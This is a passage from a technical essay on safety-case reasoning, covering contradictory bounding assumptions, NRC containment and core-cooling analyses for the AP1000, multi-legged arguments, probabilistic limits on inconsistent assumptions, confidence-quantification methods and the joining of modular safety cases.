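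*Configuration-aware Contracts* gives an example in which two opposite cases leave a gap between them. A component for wheel loaders, which are construction vehicles with a lifting arm, moves the arm automatically and switches itself off above a set speed. If the set speed is below the vehicle's top speed, a faulty speed sensor could let the arm move when it should not, so the contracts require a reliable sensor. If the set speed is equal to or above the top speed, a sensor fault cannot cause this. But the printed contracts cover only set speeds "less than" and "greater than" the top speed, so no speed-specific contract applies when the two are equal. This is probably a slip in the table, since the accompanying text groups equality with the higher set speeds, but a program that read the contracts literally would still find no case for that vehicle.

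The same example shows a limitation of weak contracts. If the reliable sensor is only a weak assumption, a customer can use an unreliable one without breaking the contract and loses only the guarantee. Sljivo and colleagues therefore let the supplier require a reliable sensor, but only in vehicles whose settings make it necessary.

A strong contract can also help show that the cases are exhaustive. *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, 2016) analyses how the arm component responds to faulty inputs. For the signal that requests automatic movement, it considers only two faults: the signal fails to arrive, or it arrives when it should not. The strong contract assumes that no other kind of fault affects that signal. If a vehicle allows another kind, its manufacturer has to extend the analysis before relying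 on it.

This works only for kinds of fault that somebody has thought of. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, argue that developers cannot reliably list everything their software depends on, and that it is "unsupportable" to reason as though the list were complete. They want a fresh safety analysis of each system that uses a software component, even when the system satisfies all of the component's stated assumptions.

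### A conclusion that changes between cases

Argument by cases also fails if the branches reach different conclusions. In Beirlaen and colleagues' system, a branch that ends in p and another that ends in q together establish only "p or q". The difference is easy to overlook when both branches use the same words.

In the vessel's safety case, an author might write "no dangerous release" in both branches. This could mean that no gas leaves the valve during an ordinary batch, but that the scrubber removes most of the gas during a runaway. If the top claim requires that no toxic gas leaves the plant, the runaway branch does not support it. "Acceptably safe" could also change meaning between branches, since people may accept a higher exposure in a rare emergency than every day.

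The author can avoid this by choosing one measurable claim for both branches, such as a maximum concentration of gas at the plant's fence. Either a shut valve or a working scrubber could keep the gas within that limit. The author then has to show that the limit is strict enough to support the top claim.

### A result that loses its condition

An author may drop a branch's condition after covering the other cases, but people can also drop it by accident when they quote a result elsewhere. Suppose the branch for ordinary batches concludes that no gas leaves through the relief valve. Someone writing the plant's emergency plan copies that sentence and decides that the neighbours do not need a gas alarm. But the emergency plan is for runaways, when the valve is supposed to open. The sentence was correct only under the assumption of an ordinary batch, which the copy omits.

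*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) explains that ISO/IEC 15026, the international standard for assurance cases, defines an inference as deriving a claim from other claims "under a specified context". The condition is therefore part of the reasoning, and anyone who moves the claim to another context has to check the inference again.

Developers can easily reuse a software figure without the conditions it depends on. In an example from Graydon and Bate, a program that reads a fuel sensor needs at most 4 kibibytes of memory for its code if developers compile it for a particular processor, with a particular compiler and optimisation turned off. When developers plan a new system around the program, they may write a new contract with the same figure and the entry "Assume: Nothing". Graydon and Bate allow this for planning, but label the new contract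 as "informative only" and as a design target that is likely to change. Without those labels, a reader could mistake the figure for a tested result about the new system.

Tools can prevent some of these mistakes. The method of Šljivo and colleagues builds a system's argument only from contracts whose assumptions the system satisfies, and reuses a piece of evidence only if the system meets all its recorded assumptions. They warn that wrongly reused evidence could give false confidence in an unsafe system. But a tool cannot check a condition that nobody recorded. The Ariane 5 rocket carried software from its predecessor that performed a calculation needed only before lift-off. Šljivo, Jaradat and colleagues recount that engineers left the calculation running after lift-off because restarting it might have taken time. During the flight, it caused an error that rebooted the processor, and the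 rocket was lost.

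## Can one analysis assume the highest value and another the lowest?

Many safety arguments depend on a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as the temperature of cooling water. An author cannot write a separate branch for every possible value, so the usual solution is a bounding assumption, which fixes the quantity at the value least favourable to the claim. If the claim holds at that value, it should hold across the whole range. But different claims can have different least favourable values, so two sub-arguments in one safety case may fix the same quantity at opposite ends of its range.

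Suppose that the vessel's coolant comes from a river and that its temperature, T, is always between 5 and 30 °C. Two claims in the safety case depend on it:

- The pressure in an ordinary batch stays below 8 bar, where the relief valve would open. Warmer coolant removes less heat, and the pressure peaks at 6 + 0.05T bar.
- No part of the wall gets colder than −10 °C, because the steel becomes brittle below that. Evaporation inside the vessel chills the coldest part of the wall to T − 12 °C.

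| Coolant temperature | Peak pressure (must stay below 8 bar) | Lowest wall temperature (must not go below −10 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 6.25 bar | **−7 °C** |
| 30 °C | **7.5 bar** | 18 °C |

The figures in bold are the worst, and both are within their limits. One engineer assumed that T = 30 to get one figure, and another assumed that T = 5 to get the other. The coolant cannot be at both temperatures at once, and the top claim needs both arguments, so the safety case is globally inconsistent if read literally.

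### What the two arguments rest on

Neither argument needs its literal assumption. The pressure argument, written out in full, has four steps:

1. The coolant is never warmer than 30 °C.
2. The peak pressure only rises as the coolant gets warmer, so it is never higher than it would be at 30 °C.
3. At 30 °C, the peak would be 7.5 bar.
4. Therefore the peak is at most 7.5 bar at every temperature in the range.

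The engineer uses "T = 30" only to work out a number in step 3, and the conclusion does not depend on T being 30. The wall argument is similar but uses the lowest coolant temperature. The coolant is never colder than 5 °C, and the wall gets warmer as the coolant does, so the wall is never colder than −7 °C.

The pressure argument therefore relies on "T is at most 30" and the wall argument on "T is at least 5". These bounds are compatible, although "T = 30" and "T = 5" are not. Both arguments also need their measure to be monotonic, meaning it only rises or only falls as T increases.

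An author can make this clear in the diagram by attaching the assumption "the coolant is between 5 and 30 °C" once, above both goals. Each goal then begins "for every coolant temperature in this range". If an oval contains only "the coolant is at 30 °C", someone working lower in the argument might mistakenly rely on it to argue that the coolant pipes cannot freeze.

No coolant temperature is conservative for every purpose. If the engineer responsible for the wall copies the pressure team's "conservative" value of 30 °C, the calculated wall temperature is 18 °C, 28 degrees above the limit, while the true margin in winter is 3 degrees. If the river cooled to 1 °C, the wall would reach −11 °C and become brittle, but the calculation would still give 18 °C.

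The range needs evidence, such as river records and an alarm on the coolant supply. The pressure stays below 8 bar as long as the coolant is below 40 °C, and the wall stays warm enough as long as the coolant is at least 2 °C. Both arguments therefore still hold if the range is somewhat wrong, though the margin is much smaller at the cold end.

### When the worst value is in the middle

The vessel's safety case also has to show that the coolant corrodes the wall by no more than 0.15 millimetres (mm) a year. Suppose most of the corrosion comes from bacteria that grow best at 18 °C, and the yearly rate in mm is

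0.2 − 0.001(T − 18)²

The corrosion rate exceeds the limit from about 11 to 25 °C, which is more than half of the range and probably covers the temperature for most of the year. At 18 °C the rate is 0.2 mm, a third above the limit. An engineer who checks only the two ends of the range will conclude that corrosion is not a problem, because the rate is far below the limit at both: 0.031 mm at 5 °C and 0.056 mm at 30 °C.

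If the measure is monotonic, the worst value is at one end of the range. But the corrosion rate rises up to 18 °C and falls afterwards, so the worst temperature is inside the range. An engineer who knows the formula can split the range at 18 °C. The rate is then monotonic in each part, and 18 °C is the worst end of both.

Without a formula, the engineer can measure the rate at several temperatures. Measurements every 5 degrees from 5 to 30 °C would reveal this problem, since the rate at 20 °C is 0.196 mm. But the rate could peak higher between two measurements, so the engineer also needs an upper bound on how much it changes per degree, which in this example is 0.026 mm. No temperature in the range is more than 2.5 degrees from a measurement, so the rate is never higher than 0.196 + 2.5 × 0.026 = 0.261 mm. This would show that the rate meets a limit of 0.3 mm, even if the engineer hasn't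 found the peak.

Monotonicity is therefore a separate claim that needs support. Physics often supports it for temperatures and pressures, but support is harder to find when, for example, an AI developer tests one model variant and treats it as the worst case.

### Adding risks and subtracting credits

A company may want a single figure for the total risk. Let R₁(T) be the yearly risk that the vessel bursts from overpressure and R₂(T) the yearly risk that it cracks from cold. Let M₁ and M₂ be the highest values that these risks reach anywhere in the range. At every temperature, R₁(T) is at most M₁ and R₂(T) is at most M₂, so

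R₁(T) + R₂(T) ≤ M₁ + M₂

Adding the two maxima is therefore conservative, even if they occur at different temperatures. The sum may be impossible to reach, but the actual total can never exceed it.

Suppose that as the coolant warms from 5 to 30 °C, the risk of bursting rises steadily from 1 to 4 in a million and the risk of cracking falls steadily from 5 to 1 in a million. The two maxima add up to 9 in a million, but the true total peaks at 6 in a million, at 5 °C. If the company's target is 10 in a million, the simple sum is enough to show that the vessel meets it. If the target is 8, the sum exceeds it even though the vessel meets the target at every temperature. The engineers can then add the two risks at each temperature and use the highest total.

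This reasoning does not extend to safety credits. A credit is an allowance in a calculation for something that reduces harm, such as the vessel's scrubber. Let H(T) be the amount of gas that a runaway releases and C(T) the amount that the scrubber removes, so that H(T) − C(T) reaches the neighbours. To be sure of not underestimating this, the engineer has to subtract the smallest credit from the largest release:

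H(T) − C(T) ≤ (highest H) − (lowest C)

Subtracting the largest credit gives a figure that is never above the true worst case and is often below it. At the temperature where the release is highest, the scrubber removes at most its maximum, so the amount reaching the neighbours is at least (highest H) − (highest C).

Suppose a runaway reaction releases 10 kg of gas when the coolant is at 5 °C and 20 kg when it is at 30 °C. The coolant and the scrubber's water come from the same river. Cold water dissolves more gas, so the scrubber can remove 18 kg at 5 °C but only 12 kg at 30 °C. If one team reports the highest release, 20 kg, and another reports the scrubber's best performance, 18 kg, someone who subtracts the two will conclude that only 2 kg reaches the neighbours. In summer, when the river is at 30 °C, 8 kg would reach them. If the limit is 5 kg, the safety case would pass even though the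 plant can exceed the limit.

The two teams assumed 30 °C and 5 °C, as the engineers did for pressure and wall temperature. But 5 °C is the least favourable temperature for the wall and the most favourable for the scrubber. The contradiction matters here because the 2 kg result requires warm coolant in the reactor and cold water in the scrubber at the same time.

### Containment strength and core cooling

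US licensing rules for nuclear power plants deliberately use opposite bounding assumptions. In a pressurised water reactor (PWR), water at high pressure carries heat away from the fuel, and a strong, sealed structure called the containment encloses the reactor. If a large pipe breaks, much of the escaping water turns to steam, which raises the pressure in the containment, and the fuel begins to lose its cooling. A licence applicant must show that the containment can withstand the pressure and that emergency water will cool the fuel in time.

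Higher containment pressure makes the strength claim harder to support and the cooling claim easier. In *Minimum Containment Pressure Analysis for Emergency Core Cooling System Performance Capability Studies* (1975), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained that emergency water has to displace the steam that forms in the reactor vessel, and that it floods the core faster when containment pressure is higher. The two analyses therefore take their margins "in opposite directions". The NRC warned that the cooling analysis, which assumes low pressure, "cannot be used to determine the containment design basis".

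Both halves of this approach are still in the rules. For strength, NRC's *PWR Dry Containments, Including Subatmospheric Containments* (2007) tells applicants to analyse a broken coolant pipe combined with the loss of the plant's outside electricity supply and whichever single equipment failure gives the highest pressure. For cooling, *Appendix K to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a pressure no higher than one "calculated conservatively for this purpose", and the calculation must include the effects of all installed systems that reduce pressure. "Conservatively" alone does not indicate a direction, but NRC's *Containment Functional Design* (2007) paraphrases the rule as requiring a "conservatively low value".

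One analysis assumes that a piece of safety equipment has failed, while the other assumes that all the pressure-reducing equipment works. NRC's *Minimum Containment Pressure Model for PWR ECCS Performance Evaluation* (2007) specifies that the low-pressure calculation should assume every spray and fan runs at full capacity, and should use the lowest gas temperature and pressure and the highest humidity that occur within the limits of normal operation. Plants that use stores of ice to condense the steam are an exception and should use the highest gas temperature, so the least favourable end of the range can depend on the design even for a single claim.

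Revision 17 of the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, in which the manufacturer, Westinghouse, describes the reactor, includes both calculations. Their inputs differ as follows.

| Input | High-pressure calculation (strength) | Low-pressure calculation (cooling) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting temperature in the containment | 49 °C (120 °F) | 32 °C (90 °F) |
| Starting pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi) | 15.7 | 14.7 |
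| Relative humidity | 0% | 99% |
| Air temperature outside the containment shell | 46 °C (115 °F) | −18 °C (0 °F) |
| Volume of the containment | Standard value | 1.1 times the standard value |
| Surfaces that absorb heat | Standard area | 2.1 times the standard area |

The AP1000 cools its containment by running water down the outside of the steel shell. In the high-pressure calculation, Westinghouse assumes that no water arrives for the first 337 seconds and that a failed valve limits the supply to two of the three lines. In the low-pressure calculation, it assumes that the outside of the shell stays at −18 °C throughout the accident.

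The highest calculated pressure is 57.8 psi above atmospheric pressure, about 2 per cent below the design pressure of 59 psi. NRC guidance recommends a margin of at least 10 per cent for new designs, although applicants may justify an alternative. In the cooling analysis, Westinghouse finds that the reactor meets the federal requirements. According to NRC guidance, one of these is that the metal tubes around the fuel must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).

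The two analyses are compatible for the same reason as the two coolant calculations. The strength argument holds only if the real pressure is at most the high figure, and the cooling argument holds only if it is at least the low one. A real accident can meet both conditions, even though no accident could match all the inputs in both columns of the table. The NRC guidance also includes a check between the two branches that the lowest calculated containment pressure is not below the pressure the applicant used in the cooling analysis.

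### Finding the least favourable value

A value described as conservative is not always the most extreme value in the range. In the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, Westinghouse also analyses a third hazard, in which the containment cools so much that the higher pressure outside could damage it. That analysis assumes outside air at −40 °C (−40 °F) and a steady wind of 48 miles per hour. The low-pressure calculation for core cooling assumes outside air at −18 °C, although colder air would lower the pressure further.

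This complies with NRC guidance, which asks only for a "reasonably low" outside temperature. The extra heat-absorbing surfaces and the permanently cold shell may more than offset the difference. But the cooling argument then depends on the combined effect of several allowances, and a reviewer cannot confirm that effect by checking that each input is at its extreme.

The AP1000 also has a real counterpart to the corrosion problem. When a steam pipe breaks, the amount of steam and energy that escapes depends on the reactor's power. At low power the steam generators hold more water, which can escape as steam, and at high power the plant holds more energy. Because these effects oppose each other, Westinghouse could not identify the worst power level in advance, so it analysed 0, 30, 70 and 101 per cent of full power. The highest pressure was 57.3 psi, at 30 per cent. Assuming that the highest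 power was the worst case would have given a peak of 53.7 psi, which is 3.6 psi too low.

For the same kind of break, temperature was highest at 101 per cent power, though only by about one degree. The assumption that bounds pressure therefore does not bound temperature, even within a single accident. Pressure could be higher somewhere between the four power levels analysed, but it would have to exceed the highest result by 1.7 psi to reach the design pressure.

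Appendix K requires a search of this kind for one important input, a coefficient that sets how fast water escapes through the break. Applicants must try at least three values between 0.6 and 1.0. If the results suggest that the fuel would get hottest at an even lower value, they must extend the range until they find the maximum temperature. They must also assume that the reactor's main pumps have jammed if that makes the fuel hotter, and otherwise that the pumps spin freely. Appendix K treats credits as the scrubber example suggests. Applicants must use "minimum plausible values" for physical effects that help to shut down the nuclear reaction as the water heats up and boils.

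Some analyses have also taken credit for the containment pressure created by the accident to keep emergency pumps working. These pumps may not work properly if the pressure at their inlets is too low. The bounding value for this credit is the lowest pressure that could occur. If the containment leaks badly, there may be no extra pressure, so a single leak could both release radioactive gas and stop the pumps that cool the fuel. At a 2008 meeting of an NRC advisory committee, committee member Said Abdel-Khalik described this credit as a long-standing "issue of concern". Plant owners were then developing a method to quantify the uncertainty in it.

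## Can independent lines of support rest on contradictory assumptions?

The two nuclear analyses support different claims, and the plant is safe only if both claims are true. But an author can give two separate arguments for the same claim, hoping that one will hold if the other fails. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument and each line of support a leg. The legs can rest on contradictory assumptions as long as either leg would be enough by itself.

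*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives several examples from practice. A British defence standard suggested supporting a claim about software with both a mathematical proof and statistical testing. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, one argument for the protection software was based on the quality of the development process, and the other on direct examination of the finished software. Sometimes the arguments use the same evidence and differ only in who analyses it.

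### What a contradiction does to the arithmetic

Suppose the chemical company has lost the records showing which steel the vessel's wall is made of. An inspector thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is steel P, 30 per cent that it is steel Q, and 10 per cent that it is something else. One engineer calculates that a wall of steel P would hold 12 bar, and another calculates that a wall of steel Q would too. Their assumptions contradict each other, because the wall cannot be both. But the wall would hold 12 bar if either assumption were true, so the company can be at least 90 per cent confident that it does.

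More generally, let A and B be the assumptions of two lines of support, each of which establishes a claim G if its assumption is true. Then G is true whenever A or B is true, so

P(G) ≥ P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

This is a minimum because G may be true even if A and B are both false. For example, a third kind of steel might also be strong enough. If A and B contradict each other, the last term is zero. Otherwise it subtracts the overlap, where one line only repeats the other's support.

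The result is different if the top claim needs both lines. Suppose one engineer assumes steel P to show that the wall does not become brittle, and another assumes steel Q to show that it does not corrode. The safety case then supports the top claim only if the wall is made of both steels at once, which has a probability of zero. With P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.3, the two lines guarantee the following confidence.

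| Relationship between the assumptions | Either line is enough | The claim needs both lines |
|---|---|---|
| A and B exclude each other | 0.9 | 0 |
| A and B are independent | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| B is true only when A is true | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A contradiction between the assumptions is therefore best when either line of support is enough on its own, and worst when the claim needs both. In the second case, the zero means that the safety case gives the claim no support, not that the wall will fail.

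The probabilities of contradictory assumptions cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. If the company is 90 per cent sure of steel P, it can be at most 10 per cent sure of steel Q, so evidence for one assumption counts against the other. Suppose instead that the company starts out 60 per cent sure of steel P and 30 per cent sure of steel Q, and a chemical test gives a result that is three times as likely for steel P as for any other material. The probability of steel P rises to 82 per cent, and that of steel Q falls to 14 per cent. The leg based on steel Q is now less than half as strong, but the confidence from both legs together has risen from 90 to 95 per cent, because the test also makes it less likely that the material is neither P nor Q.

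Separate teams can easily miss a contradiction between their assumptions. If one team is 90 per cent sure the steel is P and another is 80 per cent sure it is Q, someone might multiply their doubts (0.1 × 0.2) and report 98 per cent confidence. But the steel cannot be both, and the two figures add up to 170 per cent, so at least one team is overconfident. The company should find out which before using either figure.

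### Stating alternatives in GSN

Under SCSC's standard, a goal with two strategies or two items of evidence beneath it needs both. Drawing the two strength calculations as two strategies under one goal therefore does not tell the reader that either is enough. Read literally, the diagram would reduce confidence from 90 per cent to zero, because it requires both calculations and their assumptions cannot both be true.

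GSN has a symbol for a choice, a solid diamond that can carry a label such as "1 of 3". It belongs to an extension for argument patterns, which are reusable outlines that authors adapt to their own systems. The diamond marks the options open to an author, who normally has to choose and remove the symbol before delivering the finished argument. Authors therefore cannot use it to show the final reader that several complete lines of support are alternatives.

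The author can write an argument by cases instead, using three sub-goals:

- If the wall is steel P, it holds 12 bar.
- If the wall is steel Q, it holds 12 bar.
- The wall is steel P or steel Q.

In line with the standard, the parent goal depends on all three sub-goals, and they are compatible. The inspector's 10 per cent doubt is now part of the last sub-goal, where a reviewer can see it.

### Doubt about assumptions and doubt about evidence

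A leg can also fail when its assumption is true, because its evidence may be misleading. Bloomfield and Littlewood separate these two sources of doubt in an example where the claim is that protection software fails less than once per thousand demands. If the software handles 4,603 test demands without failing, engineers can be 99 per cent confident in the claim, provided that the tests represent real use. If they are only 99 per cent sure of that, their doubt about the claim rises from 1 to about 2 per cent. Further tests of the same kind would not reduce the added doubt, but a second leg with a different assumption might.

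Let a be the doubt about the claim that remains when a leg's assumption is true, and let p be the probability that the assumption is false. Bloomfield and Littlewood make the cautious assumption that the claim is false whenever the leg's assumption is. The doubt from one leg is then at most

a(1 − p) + p

For two equally strong legs, let r be the probability that both assumptions are false. If two working legs give no more confidence than one, the doubt is at most

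a(1 − r) + r

When a and p are both 0.1, one leg gives 81 per cent confidence. The benefit of adding the other leg depends on r.

| Probability that both assumptions are false (r) | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 0.05 | 85.5% |
| 0.01 (the figure for independent assumptions) | 89.1% |
| 0 (they are never false together) | 90% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood consider independence unlikely. If engineers discover that their tests did not represent real use, they may have misunderstood the system in other ways too, which makes the specification behind a proof more doubtful. Safety case authors could try to choose legs whose weaknesses rarely coincide, but Bloomfield and Littlewood expect such legs to need more evidence.

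They describe the two assumptions behind several of these figures as "mutually exclusive", but that cannot be right. If two assumptions exclude each other, at least one is always false, so two equally likely assumptions must each be false at least half the time, which rules out p = 0.1. The formula still works for the figures in the table because it does not require the assumptions to exclude each other.

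The benefit is much larger when the assumptions really are exclusive. Suppose exactly one of them is true and each is equally likely, so p = 0.5 and r = 0. If a is still 0.1, each leg alone gives only 45 per cent confidence, but together they give 90 per cent. A reviewer who judged the legs one at a time would probably reject both.

Legs can also contradict each other through their evidence. In another of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, a testing leg gives 81 per cent confidence and a proof leg gives 90 per cent. Together they give 98.1 per cent if their assumptions are independent. The proof is supposed to show that the software has no faults, so a single failure in testing refutes it. But the claim allows occasional failures, so the testing leg may be strong enough to support the claim without the proof. One failure alongside 6,635 successful demands would still give 99 per cent confidence,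 provided that the tests represent real use.

### When the legs share a doubt

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied the combination of testing and proof in more detail using a Bayesian network, which is a graph of uncertain quantities and the probabilities that connect them. Each leg of their argument relies on something that could be wrong. The testing leg relies on an "oracle", the procedure that decides whether the software responded correctly to each test, and the proof leg relies on the specification against which engineers verify the software.

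In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and the two together leave 0.045. This large improvement comes from an unusual set of beliefs, in which the oracle has a 71 per cent chance of being correct if the specification is wrong but only a 38 per cent chance if the specification is right. The two possible mistakes therefore tend not to occur together.

Littlewood and Wright expect the opposite in practice, since a mistake in the specification can easily lead to a mistake in the oracle. In their example, the specification and the oracle each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and both are wrong 10 per cent of the time, instead of the 4 per cent that independence would give. The remaining doubt is 0.12 with proof alone, 0.074 with testing alone and 0.062 with both, so adding the proof to the tests reduces it only slightly.

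How far the mistakes overlap can matter more than how likely each one is. In another example, the specification has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The remaining doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is always right in those cases, but 0.098, more than 400 times as large, if it is always wrong.

A second leg can even reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright describe an expert who starts 80 per cent confident in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6 per cent, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96 per cent. With both, the expert's confidence is only 96.7 per cent, lower than with the tests alone.

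This happens because the proof makes it more likely that the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright assume that any software will pass verification against a wrong specification. The expert also believes that fewer than 1 per cent of systems are free of faults, so software would rarely pass against a correct one. After the successful tests, a pass raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04 per cent to 3.7 per cent. The expert associates wrong specifications with unreliable software and faulty oracles, so the tests become less convincing too. Littlewood and Wright doubt that all of these beliefs are realistic, and they leave open whether the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems.

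### How much doubt a contradiction requires

Probabilities also limit how confident anyone can be in a set of assumptions that contradict one another. For n assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, let dᵢ = 1 − P(Aᵢ) be the doubt about each. If the assumptions cannot all be true, their doubts must add up to at least 1. The proof is short:

1. In every possible situation, at least one assumption is false. So P(at least one is false) = 1.
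2. This probability is at most d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ. Adding the doubts counts each situation with a false assumption at least once, and more than once if several assumptions are false in it.
3. Therefore d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≥ 1.

If all the assumptions have the same probability, it can be at most 1 − 1/n.

| Number of contradictory assumptions | Highest probability they can all have |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
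| 3 | 66.7% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

The two-thirds limit for V1, V2 and V3 during a runaway is the case where n = 3. A hundred assumptions that are each 99 per cent probable can be jointly contradictory, because their probabilities of being false add up to 1. Twenty such assumptions cannot, because those probabilities add up to only 0.2, which leaves at least an 80 per cent chance that all twenty are true.

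This gives reviewers a quick test for consistency. If the total doubt is below 1, the assumptions are consistent. They may also be consistent if the total is above 1. For example, a hundred unrelated assumptions, each held with 98 per cent confidence, have a total doubt of 2 but may all be true.

The test also requires the probabilities to be consistent with one another. Reviewers who each saw only one branch may give probabilities that are not, so a low total of their figures proves nothing.

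### Lotteries and prefaces

Philosophers know this problem from two paradoxes. Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox in 1961, and it has the same structure as the example of the plant with twenty valves, exactly one of them faulty. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. If a person therefore accepts that each ticket will lose, these beliefs together imply that no ticket will win.

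In the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, an author has good reasons for every statement in a book but admits in the preface that the book probably contains mistakes. The statements and the admission cannot all be true, although each is reasonable. Similarly, if a long safety case contains 500 independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is less than 1 per cent. Its author could reasonably assert each claim and also assert that at least one is false.

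Kyburg responded by giving up the rule that anyone who accepts two claims must also accept that both are true. A person can then accept that each ticket will lose without accepting that they all will. This removes the paradox, but a safety case can hardly do without the rule, because conjunctive support consists of accepting several sub-goals and concluding that they all hold.

Other philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey, prefer to assign probabilities to uncertain claims rather than "accept" them. The safety case's author would then be 99 per cent confident in each claim and less than 1 per cent confident that all 500 are true, without contradiction. But every step of the argument would need a calculation, and the result would depend on how the claims are related.

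Another reply is that high probability alone is not a good enough reason to accept a claim. Someone who knows only the odds has no particular reason to think that ticket 1 will lose. Likewise, an engineer who knows only that nineteen of the twenty valves work should not accept that valve 1 works, but could accept it after testing that valve. This reply is less helpful with the preface paradox, because the author has specific evidence for every statement.

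Anyone who uses Rushby's threshold for accepting claims could limit the total doubt as well as the doubt about each claim. If the doubts about all the accepted claims add up to 5 per cent, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that all are true, however the claims are related. For 500 claims, that allows an average doubt of only 0.01 per cent. Few authors could achieve this, which is a reason to make the top claim depend on fewer claims or to give it alternative support.

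### Recent methods for calculating confidence

The same probabilities can justify very different levels of confidence depending on how the sub-claims are related, so Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, choose a formula to fit that relationship. They rely partly on Fréchet bounds, the highest and lowest probabilities that a combination of claims can have when the dependence between them is unknown. For example, when two lines of support each remove 49 per cent of the doubt about a claim, the combined confidence is 49 per cent if they remove the same doubts, 74 per cent if they are independent and 98 per cent if they remove entirely different doubts.

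When several claims must all be true, the lowest possible probability that they are is 1 minus the sum of the doubts, or zero if that is negative. This bound is safe but can be uninformative. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) considers the claim that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. It gives 48 per cent confidence that the company detects new cyber attacks in time, 81 per cent that it then updates the safety case in time, and 56 per cent that it then takes the system offline in time. The doubts add up to 1.15, so the bound is zero, and on these figures alone the three claims could be contradictory. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each later estimate already assumes success at the earlier stages, so multiplying the three is correct and gives about 22 per cent.

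Bloomfield and Rushby reject the idea that a reader who dislikes one leg can simply rely on the other. They calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound, and for that every sub-claim must be true. An author who asserts both "the wall is steel P" and "the wall is steel Q" would fail this check. The author could instead divide the argument into separate cases and weight each by its probability. For the vessel's wall, this gives

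0.6 × 100% + 0.3 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%

The argument would probably still fail the logical check, because nobody has shown that a wall of some other material would hold 12 bar. The company would have to identify the steel or show that the remaining risk is negligible. This is stricter than asking whether 90 per cent is high enough.

This order of checks is also their main answer to Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, who examined twelve earlier methods for quantifying confidence. Graydon and Holloway altered the published examples and found that the methods could produce implausible results. In one kind of counterexample, many strong sub-claims hide a very weak one, as when nineteen have 95 per cent confidence and one has 5 per cent, but the average is still 90.5 per cent. In another, confidence that a hazard list is complete falls from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, but the calculated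 confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers would have rejected such arguments as unsound before calculating anything. In the hazard-list example, their own formula would also multiply the result by the confidence that the list is complete, leaving only 0.009 per cent. The reply is convincing where a weak claim is easy to see, but contradictory assumptions are harder to spot because each branch can look sound when read alone. If two branches each have 95 per cent confidence, their average is 95 per cent whether or not their assumptions are compatible. The method therefore depends on someone comparing the branches' assumptions during the logical check.

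Herd and colleagues use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. They have separate operations for claims that must all be true, for alternatives, and for several sources of evidence about one claim. An author can keep an assumption as a condition on a goal, or "consume" it by combining the probability of the assumption with the confidence in the goal when the assumption is true and when it is false.

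Consuming contradictory assumptions separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose one goal holds only if the wall is steel P and another only if it is steel Q. After the author consumes both assumptions, the goals have beliefs of 0.6 and 0.3, and nothing in those numbers shows that the assumptions exclude each other. The operation for claims that must both be true multiplies them to give 0.18 instead of zero. The operation for alternatives gives 0.72 instead of 0.9. Both operations require independent evidence, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge real safety cases often lack. They leave a systematic treatment of dependence to future work. An author can avoid both errors by keeping "given steel P" and "given steel Q" on the goals until the branches meet, and only then calculating the combined probability.

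## What must be checked when separately written parts are joined?

Large safety cases often combine parts written by different organisations. For example, the manufacturer of the vessel's scrubber might supply an argument that the chemical company's engineers then join to their own. Neither group has seen all of the assumptions, so they can easily miss a contradiction between the parts.

*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) proposes a method for building safety cases for aircraft in which many functions share a set of computers. Engineers can arrange the functions in many ways. A safety case covering every arrangement would cost too much, and writing a new one for each arrangement would defeat the purpose of a flexible design. The method therefore divides the safety case into modules that engineers can join, remove and replace.

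Each module has an interface, which lists:

- the goals it supports, the evidence it uses and its context, including assumptions;
- the goals that still need support from another module;
- any goals, evidence or context that it takes from other named modules.

The interface has to include context from every level of the module. V1, V2 and V3 would each appear in an interface if the vessel's overpressure argument, toxic-release argument and hazard analysis were three separate modules.

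Version 3 of GSN includes modules as an optional extension. An author can cite a goal from another module as an "away goal", which names the module that supports it. By drawing this link, the author asserts that the away goal supports the parent goal and that its context is consistent with the context and assumptions in scope for the parent. The author can instead record the link in a separate contract between the modules, which allows the supporting module to be replaced without editing the one that relies on it.

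### The four steps

SCSC's standard gives four steps for joining modules. Kelly's report had the first three, and the fourth came later.

| Step | What to check | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goal matching | Does a goal in one module fully or partly support a goal that needs support in another? | The plant needs a claim about gas, but the scrubber's module has claims only about dust |
| Consistency | Are the goals compatible, given all the context in scope for each? | The scrubber's argument assumes water below 20 °C, but the river reaches 30 °C |
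| Cross-references | Does every item cited from another module exist there? | The plant's module cites a test report that the manufacturer has withdrawn |
| Sufficiency | Are the supporting goals relevant and strong enough? | The scrubber removes 90 per cent of the gas, but the plant needs 99 per cent |

The consistency step includes inherited context, which an engineer would miss by copying only the ovals beside the matched goal.

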